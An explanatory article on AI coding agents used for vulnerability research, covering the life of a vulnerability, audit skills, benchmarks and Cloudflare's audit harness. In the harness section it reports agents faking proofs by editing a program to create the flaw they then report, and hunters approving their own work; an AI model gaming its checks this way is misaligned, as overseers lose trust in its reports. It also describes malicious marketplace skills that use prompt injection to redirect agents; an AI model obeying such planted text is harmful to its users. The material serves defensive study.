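# Security-research assistants built on coding agents: how they are set up, what they find, and their dual-use risks

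## What is a security-research assistant built on a coding agent?

This kind of security-research assistant is a general coding agent that a security team has given instructions for finding flaws in software. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code in a loop until it finishes a task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples, both built for ordinary programming. The loop also suits security work. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, describes human analysts working in a similar loop, in which they inspect evidence, form a hypothesis, call a tool, interpret the output and revise the plan.

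A security-research assistant looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone do what the software's security rules should prevent. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, a page that prints a date in the wrong format annoys people but doesn't give anyone access they shouldn't have.

### The life of a vulnerability

Suppose many public libraries run the same open-source program for their websites. When a member opens the page that lists her loans, the code checks that she has logged in but not that the loan record is hers, so any member can see what any other member has borrowed. Nothing crashes, and the page looks normal.

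Someone reading the code notices that a check seems to be missing. This step is discovery, and it produces only a candidate, because the check might be elsewhere, perhaps in shared code that every request passes through. If it is, the report is a false positive. To find out, the finder sets up a private copy of the program with two made-up members and writes a test that tries to show one of them the other's loans. If the test succeeds, it is a proof of concept, meaning a test or input that shows a reported vulnerability is real.

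An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability for an attack. The library flaw takes little work to exploit, but other flaws can take much more. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The flaw crashes the program, but they thought it would be hard to turn into a functioning exploit.

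The finder now writes privately to the maintainer, the person responsible for the project and often an unpaid volunteer. Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainer gets a set period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. The maintainer first triages the report, checking whether the flaw is real, how serious it is and whether someone else has already reported it, then writes, tests and releases a patch. The public usually learns of the flaw from a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The flaw remains in every library that has not installed the new version.

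Problems at the later stages are more common than an outsider might expect. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite one study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. An example in the library program would be a patch that protects the loans page but not the button for downloading the same list. They also cite evidence that large organisations sometimes take more than six months to install a fix for client software on 90% of their machines.

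The 90-day convention of keeping a flaw quiet makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues quote an older estimate that privately held, previously unknown flaws have about a 5.7% chance of being rediscovered each year. Tools that make flaws easier to find could raise that rate.

### What the older tools do well

Before language models arrived, two kinds of automated tool did much of the searching for bugs. One is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing FFmpeg, for example, means feeding it millions of random video files and watching for crashes. Its great advantage is that anyone can reproduce a crash by rerunning the input that caused it. If a tool that detects illegal use of memory also reports the error, there is little doubt that the error is real.

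But a fuzzer tests only the code that engineers have connected it to, and it detects only obvious failures, such as crashes. It could run against the library program for a year without reporting the loans page, because that page never crashes.

Static analysis checks source code against rules without running it. It covers rarely used code that no test reaches and takes little enough computation to repeat on every change, but it is imprecise. As *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, listing every call to a memory-copying function is not a precise way to detect a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory). The analysis has to establish what state the program is in at each call. A rule for the library program might flag every page that loads a record by its number. This would catch the faulty page, but also many sound pages whose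 checks are in another file and some, such as the opening hours, that need no check.

Sorting such a list takes someone who understands what the program is supposed to protect, and the code may not state that anywhere. Fuzzer output also needs sorting, because a hundred crashes may have a single cause, and an attacker may have no way to reach it. This is why, as Lbath and colleagues put it, human experts still did the triage, proof and repair long after the search had become automatic.

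### What a coding agent adds

An agent acts on a language model's answer, checks the result and tries again, whereas a bare model returns one answer to one prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for security research, in which the model generates a hypothesis about a possible vulnerability, chooses tools to test it and refines it based on the results. A classifier, by contrast, labels a fixed fragment of code as safe or unsafe and cannot investigate further.

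A good early example comes from Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, which built an agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. The team gave the agent a recent change to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related flaws that might remain, a task known as variant analysis. The agent read the change and guessed that SQLite mishandled certain conditions in queries. It adapted one of SQLite's own tests to check this, but the test failed because it relied on an extension missing from that build. The agent then searched the source for a built-in feature to use instead, rewrote the test, and eventually crashed the program, though in a different function from the ones it had first suspected. Its account of the flaw was vague until the crash, after which it explained the cause accurately.

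Fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the standard fuzzing set-up for SQLite did not include the feature concerned. But when the team ran a fuzzer on the right build, it still did not find the flaw in 150 CPU-hours. Such fuzzers choose which inputs to build on by measuring how much code each one exercises, which turned out to be a poor guide to this bug. I would not conclude from this that agents are better than fuzzers in general.

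The fuzzer was general-purpose and poorly suited to a text format like SQL. The team itself thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective.

The advantage is easier to see with the library flaw. An agent can read the page, suspect that a check is missing, search the other files for it, start a private copy and run the two-member test. Each step is simple, but the older tools couldn't connect them because that requires guessing what the program ought to do.

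### Four layers

Published accounts often credit "the AI" with a finding when four separate things contributed to it.

The bottom layer is the model, which takes in text and produces text. Given the loans page, it might generate a comment that a permission check seems to be missing. The coding agent is the software that gives the model tools and selects the text it receives at each step. The agent lets the model open the other files and run the test.

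A skill is a reusable folder of instructions, reference files and sometimes scripts for one kind of task. In the Agent Skills format, the agent loads only each skill's name and description at the start and reads the full instructions when a task matches. This saves space in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can hold at once. Anthropic developed the format and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published it as an open standard in December 2025. A skill for the library case might describe how the team looks for missing permission checks and what it accepts as proof. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a skill for understanding a codebase before looking for bugs in it.

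The audit harness is the surrounding program that assigns tasks to many agent runs, stores their results and checks their findings. "Harness" also has other meanings. Anthropic uses "agentic harness" for the coding agent itself, and fuzzing engineers use "harness" for the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) explains why the internet-infrastructure company needed the fourth layer. Its engineers began with a skill of about 450 lines that ran a whole audit in one session. It found real bugs, but a single run caught only about half of what several runs caught together, and tended to catch the simpler ones. After an hour or so, the context window filled up and the model lost track of earlier findings. If the session crashed, the audit had to start again. A session was also confined to one code repository, so it could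 not follow a flaw into other programs that used the code. The harness addressed these problems by storing every result in a database and giving each agent one narrow job. Within about six weeks, it covered 128 repositories.

Some setups are much simpler. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Code in an isolated container with a one-paragraph request, pointed each run at a different file, and had a final agent check the reports. They report finding thousands of serious vulnerabilities with this minimal harness, but they had an exceptionally strong model and were not trying to keep a company's whole codebase under continuous review. Cloudflare found that different models detected different shares of the bugs in the same target. A success rate therefore applies to a particular combination of layers, and we can infer little from a model's result in one harness about how it would perform in another.

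### A short history

In 2024 language models mostly performed single steps inside pipelines that people had designed, such as writing the code that connects a fuzzer to its target. An early exception was Big Sleep's discovery of a vulnerability in SQLite, which the developers fixed in October 2024 on the day they received the report. Big Sleep's creators called the results "highly experimental". The next landmark was the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a review of the competition, describes seven systems that worked for about 143 hours without human help. Their designs varied. One team kept traditional fuzzing at the centre and used models for supporting jobs, while another gave its agents as much autonomy as it could. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection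 point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43, or 68% of those planted. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, and the average cost per competition task was about $152. Teams had spent up to two years developing these purpose-built systems, and the planted flaws make the result closer to a benchmark than to a record of work on real software.

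According to Lbath and colleagues, agents had discovered, validated and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention by October 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and restricted it to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for its security abilities, which came from broader improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Around the same time, systems that anyone could sign up for were finding flaws unattended with expert-level precision. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, reached that level by October 2026. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Mythos Preview reached its partners, developed working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview in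 Anthropic's comparison on browser-engine flaws. By then, Tian and colleagues had described general coding agents as strong vulnerability detectors even without any special construction.

### Why the subject is dual use

Technology is dual use when it serves both defenders and attackers. Lbath and colleagues divide vulnerability research into four tasks (discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it and validating the patch) and judge that all but patching can serve either side. In the library example, anyone who has the test that convinces the maintainer can also learn from it how to read a stranger's loans. Attackers, like defenders, have to separate real flaws from false positives. Checking a patch also helps both sides, since an incomplete fix points to a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Google Project Zero started its variant-analysis work because attackers kept exploiting close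 variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched.

Patching mainly helps defenders, but only once people install the patch. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues report demonstrations in which models built exploits from public fixes within hours, which is worrying because patches take months to deploy.

Unlike an attacker, the owner of a program can search it before release and repair what turns up. In its case for Project Glasswing, Anthropic argues that the abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands are also invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course as fuzzers in the long run, though they allow that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. The first large-scale fuzzers did help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, as people had feared, but fuzzers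 are now a standard part of defence.

That forecast comes from a company that sells the models, and the precedent only partly applies. A fuzzer can find a crash, but someone still has to work out the cause and decide whether an attack is possible. For years, the shortage of people who could do this limited both attackers and defenders, but agents now do much of this work too.

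## How do security teams turn their expertise into skills?

An experienced auditor knows which missing checks tend to matter and which alarming-looking code is usually harmless. Much of this knowledge is never written down. A skill puts some of it into files that a coding agent can use on any project, with no need to retrain the model.

### What a skill contains

A skill requires only one file, a text file named SKILL.md. The file opens with a short header that gives the skill's name, what it does, and when to use it. The instructions follow in ordinary prose and lists. A skill for the library program with the leaky loans page might also include a script to list every page that loads a member's record.

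The most detailed account of what audit skills contain comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that often control money directly. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 public skills for auditing them. Most were small, with a median of three files per skill and 120 lines per instruction file. Rules of thumb for spotting flaws appeared in 68 skills, checklists in 65 and code examples in 52, but only 19 relied on dedicated vulnerability-analysis tools. In 46 skills, the agent had to validate a finding in some explicit way before reporting it, while the other 37 let it report directly.

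### How an agent chooses a skill

The agent receives only skill names and descriptions when a session starts, so the description largely determines whether it opens the file. Installing a skill does not guarantee that the agent will use it. Gao and colleagues made all 83 skills available to several agents without mentioning them in the task. Claude Code running Opus 4.8 opened none of them. Codex running GPT-5.5 opened at least one in each of 40 audits, though it used only 27 different skills in total.

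This may be partly because the smart-contract agents had to choose from 83 skills with overlapping purposes. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested skills across many kinds of work, gave each task its own small bundle of skills and found that agents usually opened the relevant one.

Trail of Bits adds "When to Use" and "When NOT to Use" lists to its skills' instructions. The agent reads them only after opening a skill, so they act as a second check on whether the skill fits the task. For example, an agent asked to look into the security of an unfamiliar program might open a skill for finding further instances of a known bug. No bug is known yet, so the "When NOT to Use" list rules out this use and names a more suitable skill. Such exclusions matter most in a large collection, where several descriptions could plausibly match the same request. They can also save money. The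 firm's skill for understanding code includes a warning that it is not worth running on code the user already understands.

### Understanding, hunting and judging

Trail of Bits published its collection of skills in January 2026. By September, the collection had about 8,500 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to the listing *Trail of Bits Skills Marketplace*. Three of the skills correspond to successive stages of an audit.

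The audit-context-building skill is for understanding code. A separate agent studies each function (a named block of code) and records what it guarantees, what it relies on and what remains unclear. Every claim must cite a line of code. In the library program, the function that fetches a loan record might rely on other code to have checked whose record it is. If the agent can't find that check, it writes "nothing found" and moves on. Trail of Bits considers these unsupported assumptions the most useful findings to pass to the next stage. At this stage, the agent is not allowed to call them vulnerabilities, rate their severity or suggest fixes.

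The next step is to hunt for flaws. Some of the firm's skills search for particular kinds, while Trail of Bits' *Variant Analysis* starts from a known flaw and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. The agent first writes a search pattern that matches only the known flaw. If the pattern doesn't match it, the agent has misunderstood the bug. The agent then loosens the pattern one element at a time, reading every match each time, and stops when more than half are false positives. A search that began with a flaw in the loans page might find it again in the button for downloading the same list, and then in the page for reservations.

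Trail of Bits' fp-check, short for *False Positive Check*, has the agent judge whether a suspected bug is real. The agent must restate the bug precisely, trace how an attacker's input could reach it and give a verdict of true or false positive with evidence. The firm estimates that half of all false positives are caught when the agent tries to restate them, because the claim turns out not to make sense. The agent uses a checklist for simple cases and a longer investigation for complicated ones. The instructions also list excuses for cutting corners and explain why each is wrong. For example, the fact that similar code was vulnerable elsewhere doesn't prove that this bug is real, because the calling code here may already block the attack.

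One reason to keep these stages apart is that language models are biased towards seeing bugs and overrating their severity, according to the same instructions. An agent that names a flaw while still learning the code may read everything afterwards as support for it. A separate judge can start from the claim and try to disprove it. Another reason is that a full account of a large codebase would fill the context window, so the agents write it to disk and return only short records.

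Trail of Bits gives no measurements of how much the separation helps. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (Xue, Akbarpour and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It compared 37 public security skills on known flaws in the Linux kernel. The best skills all checked an initial suspicion with a further reasoning or verification step, while weaker ones more often began with a narrow search. The skills also differed in many other ways, so this is only a correlation.

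### A specialist skill and the bug it found

The skill constant-time-analysis covers a much narrower problem. Some processor instructions, commonly those for division, take longer for some numbers than for others. If one of those numbers comes from a secret key, an attacker who can measure the time precisely may learn something about the key.

Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Analysis* splits the work between a script and the agent. The script compiles the code and flags every risky instruction, but it cannot determine whether a secret is involved, so the agent reads the source code to check. For instance, dividing the length of a public message is harmless, but dividing part of a private key is not. According to the firm, the main misuse of the skill is reporting the script's raw output as a list of vulnerabilities. A clean result applies only to one compiler, one processor type and one set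 of compiler settings, and the script cannot detect leaks through the processor's memory cache.

Trail of Bits credits this skill with the only bug on the collection's public list as of April 2026. The bug was a timing leak in RustCrypto's implementation of ML-DSA, a digital-signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. RustSec, which publishes security advisories for Rust, confirms that the ML-DSA code leaked timing information because it performed a division on a number derived from the secret key. The fix replaced the division with a constant-time calculation. The advisory text in GCVE's *GHSA-HCP2-X6J4-29J7* (2026) attributes the discovery to a constant-time analyser of compiled code, which is consistent with the list.

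A Trail of Bits employee probably found the bug. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-2255* (2025) credits it to "Tob-Scott-A", a handle that suggests someone who works there, and rates its severity as medium (6.4 out of 10). One bug is not much for such a popular collection, but the list depends on users submitting their finds and would not normally include bugs in clients' private code.

### The organisation around the skills

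Skills help little if staff won't use them. In *How we made Trail of Bits AI-native (so far)*, a post from 31 March 2026, the firm's chief executive, Dan Guido, recalls that only about 5% of the firm supported its AI programme a year earlier. He thinks that experts overrate their own judgement and that security auditors felt AI threatened their identity. People also tend to abandon a machine after seeing it make one mistake, even when it outperforms a human overall.

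The firm, which had about 140 staff, began by putting everyone on the same agent, Claude Code, so one set of skills and settings could serve the whole company. A handbook then set out which tools staff could use on which data, and why. For instance, staff may not use the code editor Cursor on client code except in blockchain work. When a client asks what software will handle its code, everyone can give the same answer.

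A maturity ladder made AI use a professional skill, with consequences for people who stay at the lowest level. At the third level, an auditor runs agents that perform whole analysis passes and draft the findings. People practised at hackathons lasting two or three days. At one, engineers had to let the agents act without approval for each step, although a colleague still reviewed every change.

That much freedom is risky on an ordinary computer, so Trail of Bits made agents run by default in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what they can reach or damage. The firm also set up a curated marketplace of outside skills, because it expected staff to install "random stuff" otherwise. These measures don't fully protect clients, because an agent can read all the code it works on, and hostile text in that code might redirect it, an attack known as prompt injection. For sensitive clients,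 the firm cuts off the agent's web access, which Guido calls a blunt instrument.

The system also gives senior auditors a reason to write down what they know. Guido presents a skill as a way to make an expert's knowledge more permanent, which is easier to accept than being replaced. In a talk reported by O'Reilly, he said he wanted the firm's expertise to "compound as code", so that each engagement adds to what auditors can use on the next. The internal collection has more than 20 plugins for particular kinds of flaw, such as loss of precision in financial calculations.

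### What the firm's figures show

In March 2026 Guido counted 94 plugins containing 201 skills, along with 84 specialised agents. These totals overstate the security collection because they include skills for writing sales proposals and tracking hours. On suitable engagements, auditors went from finding about 15 bugs a week to 200. AI was the first to find about 20% of the bugs the firm reported to clients, and an auditor validated each one.

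These figures come from a company that sells audits, and there was no control group. The firm selected engagements where the code and scope suited the method. The underlying models also improved over the same year, so some of the gain might have occurred without any skills. A bug count also doesn't measure how serious the bugs were.

The two results are hard to reconcile unless the productive engagements are rare or many of the 200 bugs never reach a client's report. If people find 15 bugs in every week of auditing, and AI adds 185 in an exceptional week and none in the others, AI would account for 20% of the total only if about one week in fifty was exceptional. Under either explanation, we can infer little about a typical audit from the jump from 15 to 200.

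The summary of a later talk, AI Council's *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* (2026), reports the same jump, but only "on some engagements". It adds that the bottleneck has moved from finding bugs to judging which ones matter. If so, a skill like fp-check may become more valuable than one that produces more candidate bugs.

### Atlassian's in-house skills

Atlassian, the maker of the project-tracking software Jira, has published a smaller set of skills built on its own coding agent, Rovo Dev. Its internal security testers, who almost always have the source code of the product they are testing, wrote eight skills that run roughly in sequence. The early ones identify the programming languages, run existing scanners, and list the addresses where the program accepts requests. Another has the agent do its own code review. Later skills sort likely true positives from false ones, score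 severity, and write up the most promising leads for a human to validate.

Most of the eight are wrappers around free tools that any team could install. The more specialised knowledge is in over 60 in-house rules, which Atlassian has not released with them. These rules describe how particular kinds of vulnerability show up in Atlassian's products, with examples of known vulnerable code and advice on finding variants. The testers built them from guides they had already written for human colleagues.

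Atlassian's practical advice is mostly about the limits of agents. It tells skill writers to expect an agent to handle only 10,000 to 30,000 characters, and to split larger jobs. It also says scripts should produce structured output and never stop to ask a question, because an agent that can't answer may hang indefinitely. The model chooses the ratings that go into a severity score, and ordinary code calculates the score. Atlassian does not report how many bugs the skills have helped to find.

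### Do skills improve results?

A fair test of skills gives the same agent the same tasks with and without them. SkillsBench ran this test on 87 tasks in eight fields, using 18 combinations of model and agent. Skills prepared by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On the cybersecurity tasks, the rate rose from 29.5% to 48.4%, but there were only seven such tasks.

Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skills before starting. All three then did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, and some followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong. This suggests the gains depended on human expertise rather than on having a plan in a file.

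Other tests are less favourable. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tried 31 public web-development skills on four models and found that average scores fell by 1.3% to 4.2%, while the number of tokens used (the units of text that models process) rose by 72% to 394%. The study put the skills' instructions into every prompt, whether or not the agent would have chosen them. Models also probably know a lot about building websites already, which would fit the conclusion of *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) that a skill's value depends on whether it supplies procedures the agent doesn't follow by default. A company's private rules about its own products are more likely to do this than a general checklist of common bugs.

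Some of the gains in SkillsBench arose because the skill contained information that was needed to pass the grading but missing from the task. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found three such tasks. In one, the grader accepted a distance only if the agent had used a particular map projection, which the skill mentioned but the task did not. Without these three tasks, the average gain in their data was still 16.1 percentage points, down from 18.7. Of the 83 tasks they could analyse, 26 showed a statistically significant improvement and none a significant loss, although the small number of runs made losses hard to detect.

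On one intrusion-detection task, which had not yet been examined, success rose from 7.7% to 78.8%. The cybersecurity category has only seven tasks, so a jump that large could account for about half of its average gain, which makes the result fragile. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) raises the broader objection that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right skill for the task.

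For security audits themselves there is one good controlled test, the smart-contract study. Gao and colleagues ran seven set-ups on 40 past audits containing 120 known flaws:

| Agent and model | Audits in which it opened a skill (of 40) | Flaws found without skills (of 120) | Flaws found with skills (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 | 79 | 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 47 | 50 |
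| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 | 36 | 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 | 34 | 31 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 62 | 64 |
| Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 34 | 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 32 | 29 |

The agents in the bottom three rows never opened a skill, yet their scores still changed by two or three flaws, which suggests how much scores vary by chance. Most of the other changes are not much bigger. The exception is GPT-5.5, which found 18 more flaws, and 16 and 22 more when the researchers repeated the experiment. It also finished slightly faster and at slightly lower cost.

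The skills did not reliably raise the share of the agent's findings that matched a known flaw, which rose in two of the three comparisons and fell in the other. That share probably understates the agent's precision, because real flaws outside the list of 120 don't count as matches.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the agent software around it. Codex opened skills in every audit with GPT-5.5 and in none with DeepSeek. But most of the other models hardly tried any skills, so the result does not show that skills are useless to them. A team could tell the agent which skill to use. The test also cannot show which of the 83 skills helped, and newer models may need them less or use them better.

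No comparable test seems to exist for audits of ordinary software, such as web applications or operating systems. The Linux study is larger, with 14,800 runs, but every run used a skill, so there is no way to tell whether even the best skill worked better than none. The researchers told the agents which files to inspect, but the agents identified the right function, the faulty statement and the type of flaw in only 11.1% of runs. Rates for individual skills ranged from 3% to 15.75%.

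The study does show that the wording of a skill matters. Xue and colleagues had a model study the flaws that five of the better skills had missed and rewrite each skill accordingly. On 100 new flaws, the success rate rose from 6.05% with the original skills to 11.2% with the revised ones. Nearly all the remaining failures came from the agent's mistakes in following the instructions, such as overlooking relevant code, rather than from gaps in the instructions. The skill that ranked first on the original set of flaws had a success rate of only 5.25% on the new ones before it was revised. The new flaws may have been harder, but a team that chooses a skill from a published ranking can expect it to do somewhat worse than its published results.

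### The risk of installing strangers' skills

A skill can contain code, and an agent may run it with the user's permissions. The skill's written instructions can also be dangerous, because they can lead the agent to download a program or send files elsewhere. Security teams are attractive targets, since their agents often have access to confidential code and details of unpatched flaws.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, examined 3,984 skills, most of them from the marketplace ClawHub. Manual review confirmed that 76 were malicious, including skills that stole passwords or installed backdoors. Eight were still available when the report came out in February. All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection, which could make the agent accept code that a person would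 reject.

Snyk's automated scanner found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills and an issue of some kind in 36.8%. These percentages don't measure malice, because the lower-level warnings cover risky habits, such as handling passwords carelessly or reading untrusted web pages, and Snyk did not have time to check every flagged skill by hand. Confirmed malicious skills make up 1.9% of the total. *ClawdPwned*, a separate audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, judged 49 likely to be malicious, also 1.9%. The two samples probably overlap, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

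Security skills may need more scrutiny than most. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1% of skills, and these were 3.5 times as common in security and attack-testing skills as in documentation skills. Legitimate code may explain part of the difference, since a skill for testing defences can contain code that resembles an attack. This resemblance also makes malicious security skills harder to spot.

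Snyk's scan found no critical warnings in the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues still advise against treating popularity as proof of safety, since sellers of malicious skills can inflate download counts. They recommend scanning a skill and reading it and its scripts before installing it. A review can still go out of date, because some skills fetch instructions from a web address each time they run, and whoever controls that address can change the instructions later.

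## How does an automated audit get from source code to a confirmed finding?

A coding agent can produce a long list of suspected flaws in an afternoon. Most of an audit harness checks which of them are real, which are duplicates, and which matter. Cloudflare has published the fullest account of this process in two posts from May and June 2026, and has released the skill it started from.

### Why one session was not enough

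The original skill of about 450 lines already contained most of the process. Three agents studied the code in parallel and described its architecture. Other agents, called hunters, each took one class of attack and tried to break the program instead of reviewing it. Validators then tried to disprove the hunters' findings. The surviving findings went into a readable report and a data file. A script checked the data file's format, and a fresh agent checked every finding against the source code again.

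All this happened in a single session, which could fail if the context window filled up, the session crashed or a flaw spanned several repositories. When the window fills up, a coding agent condenses its history, which can erase earlier findings. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's first account of the work, estimates that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target. Coding agents suit a single task, such as fixing a bug, whereas an audit consists of thousands of small, separate investigations. The harness therefore gives each agent a job small enough to use less than a quarter of its context window.

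Every stage also saves its findings as they appear, so if the connection drops or the run hits a usage limit, only the task in progress is lost. Cloudflare recommends building this before running many agents in parallel.

A less obvious failure occurred when error messages arrived as ordinary text. The harness treated them as normal answers and recorded the task as finished with nothing found, so a failed search looked the same as clean code. The harness now checks the text of each response and reruns the task if a hunter finishes without any findings.

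An audit sometimes has to cover more than one repository. Suppose the library program uses a component from another repository to read the cover images that members upload. A flaw in that component matters if a member's image can reach the faulty code. Checking this requires reading both repositories, because the flaw is in the component and the code that passes it members' images is in the library program.

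Turning the skill into a harness was mostly mechanical. Cloudflare's engineers gave each phase its own agent, added a database and wrote a program to hand out tasks. The instructions for hunting changed very little. The engineers advise other teams to start with a skill too, and to add a stage only when not having it slows them down. In their view, the smallest useful harness has a mapping stage, a hunting stage, a validation stage and a database. Tracing flaws across repositories can wait until a team has more than one repository that matters.

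### What each stage is for

The full system has two parts. A discovery harness finds and checks flaws, and a validation system decides what to do about those flaws and about findings from other sources.

Discovery begins with mapping, in which agents record how to build the program, where outside input enters it and where its trust boundaries are. A trust boundary is a point where the program should check what the other side claims instead of trusting it. The library program has one between members and librarians, and another between any two members. The harness comes with about ten classes of attack, and the mapping agents can add classes that suit the codebase. For the library program, it would make sense to add one member reading another's borrowing history.

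The map keeps later agents focused. Cloudflare found that a model told to find vulnerabilities in a whole repository drifts from place to place. The model works much more like a human researcher when the task names one kind of flaw, one function and the trust boundary around it.

Hunting uses nearly all of the computing budget. Typically about fifty hunters run at once, each looking for one class of attack in one part of the code. They can compile and run pieces of the program, and Cloudflare says quality improved most when it gave them a sandbox to crash things in. A hunter that finds something suspicious outside its task hands it to a new agent and carries on. About 9% of tasks start this way, though the figure varies a lot between models.

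When an agent needs something it doesn't have, such as a particular operating system for testing, it can add it to a wish list. A person supplies the missing item and the harness reruns the task. The agents had made 25,472 such requests by June, or about 200 per repository, so even a highly automated audit leaves people a lot of work preparing test environments. Cloudflare had also connected Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, but the hunters never used it in a month of runs.

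Each finding then goes to a validator, which rereads the code and tries to disprove the claim. For the library flaw, it would look for a permission check that the hunter had missed.

The gap-filling stage corrects for models' tendency to drift towards the kinds of attack that have already produced findings. The harness divides each repository into a grid, with areas of code along one side and classes of attack along the other, and creates new tasks for cells that have had little attention. An extra pass costs about half as much as the first hunt. Cloudflare keeps adding passes until they stop producing findings, although a later run may turn up bugs that an earlier one missed.

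Removing duplicates is hard because one flaw can look like several. For example, the loans page and the button for downloading the same list might both rely on one function that lacks a check. A single fix would close both findings, but matching file names or wording won't reveal this. Having a model compare every pair of findings would be far too expensive, since a pool of 13,841 findings contains about 96 million pairs. Ordinary code therefore shortlists findings that share files, functions, trust boundaries or unusual words, and an agent then judges whether one fix would deal with several of them.

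Tracing lets the audit follow a flaw across repositories. When agents confirm a flaw in shared code, the harness sends a tracing agent to each program that uses the code to check whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw through that program. If it can, hunters get new tasks in that program. In its May account, Cloudflare calls this the most important stage because it shows which flaws an attacker can reach.

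After that, the validation system judges whether the flaw is exposed in practice. An agent consults deployment records, configuration, internal documentation and existing tickets to find out whether the faulty code runs in production and which team owns it. It also checks whether the newest version still contains the flaw. A missing permission check on a page that no library has switched on is a real flaw, but the fix can wait. Cloudflare found that models do better when asked separately whether code is faulty and whether an attacker can reach it, because each question is narrower than the two combined.

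Finally, another agent drafts a patch, which a person must review before it is added to the product.

Some of these jobs no longer use a model. In the May account, an agent wrote the final report and corrected its formatting, but by June a script did both.

### Proofs that prove nothing

An agent's false findings can be more convincing than a scanner's, because they often come with code that runs. Cloudflare has seen agents edit a program to make their own exploit work and then report the flaw they created. In the library program, an agent could delete the line that checks who owns a loan record and then report that the check is missing. To prevent this, the harness requires the proof of concept to be a test that runs against the original code.

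Cloudflare generally treats a finding with no working test as fake, but the harness keeps a separate category for plausible findings that someone must reproduce by hand before anyone trusts them. Without this category, the rule would throw out real flaws that are hard to reproduce.

A test can pass against the original code without revealing a vulnerability. Cloudflare's example is a test showing that a function designed to execute commands does so, which an agent then reports as a critical vulnerability. The library equivalent would be a test that logs in as a librarian and displays a member's loans, which librarians are supposed to see. Hunters must therefore say which boundary a flaw crosses, or which assumption it breaks, before they can file it.

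Agents also have to say who the attacker is. Otherwise they report permitted actions as vulnerabilities, such as a user changing a database they have permission to change. The form puts these questions first, which makes it harder for an agent to write an exploit and then invent an attacker to fit it.

Cloudflare's *security-audit*, a later version of the published skill, sets out this standard in more detail. A confirmed finding must identify the less trusted party, the control that should have stopped that party, the person or resource affected and a concrete result. A report that the library program doesn't follow a recommended practice would fail, because it doesn't show that anyone is harmed. If the answer depends on something outside the source code, such as how a company has configured its servers, the agent must put the finding in a separate group marked as needing validation, without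 a severity rating. This is sensible, because a high rating can lead a team to prioritize a guess.

Ordinary code catches the simplest errors. It checks that the files and paths named in a finding exist, and that the proposed test and patch are valid code. These checks take little compute and don't depend on a model's judgement, but a finding can pass all of them and still be wrong.

A hunter asked to check its own work tends to approve it, so the validator has different instructions and can only test other agents' claims, not file its own findings. The second half of the system also uses a different model from the first. This second model is likely to catch some errors that the first would repeat, but it is not the unbiased judge Cloudflare describes, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public code and can share the same misconceptions. Its agreement is therefore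 weaker evidence than a test that anyone can rerun.

The share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11% over time. Cloudflare attributes this to better information from the mapping stage, but a more lenient validator would produce the same fall. The share of findings that Cloudflare classes as high-integrity rose from 35% to 58% over the same period, but that figure also depends on the system's own verdicts. If people checked a sample of the findings, they could determine whether the findings had improved or the validator had become more lenient.

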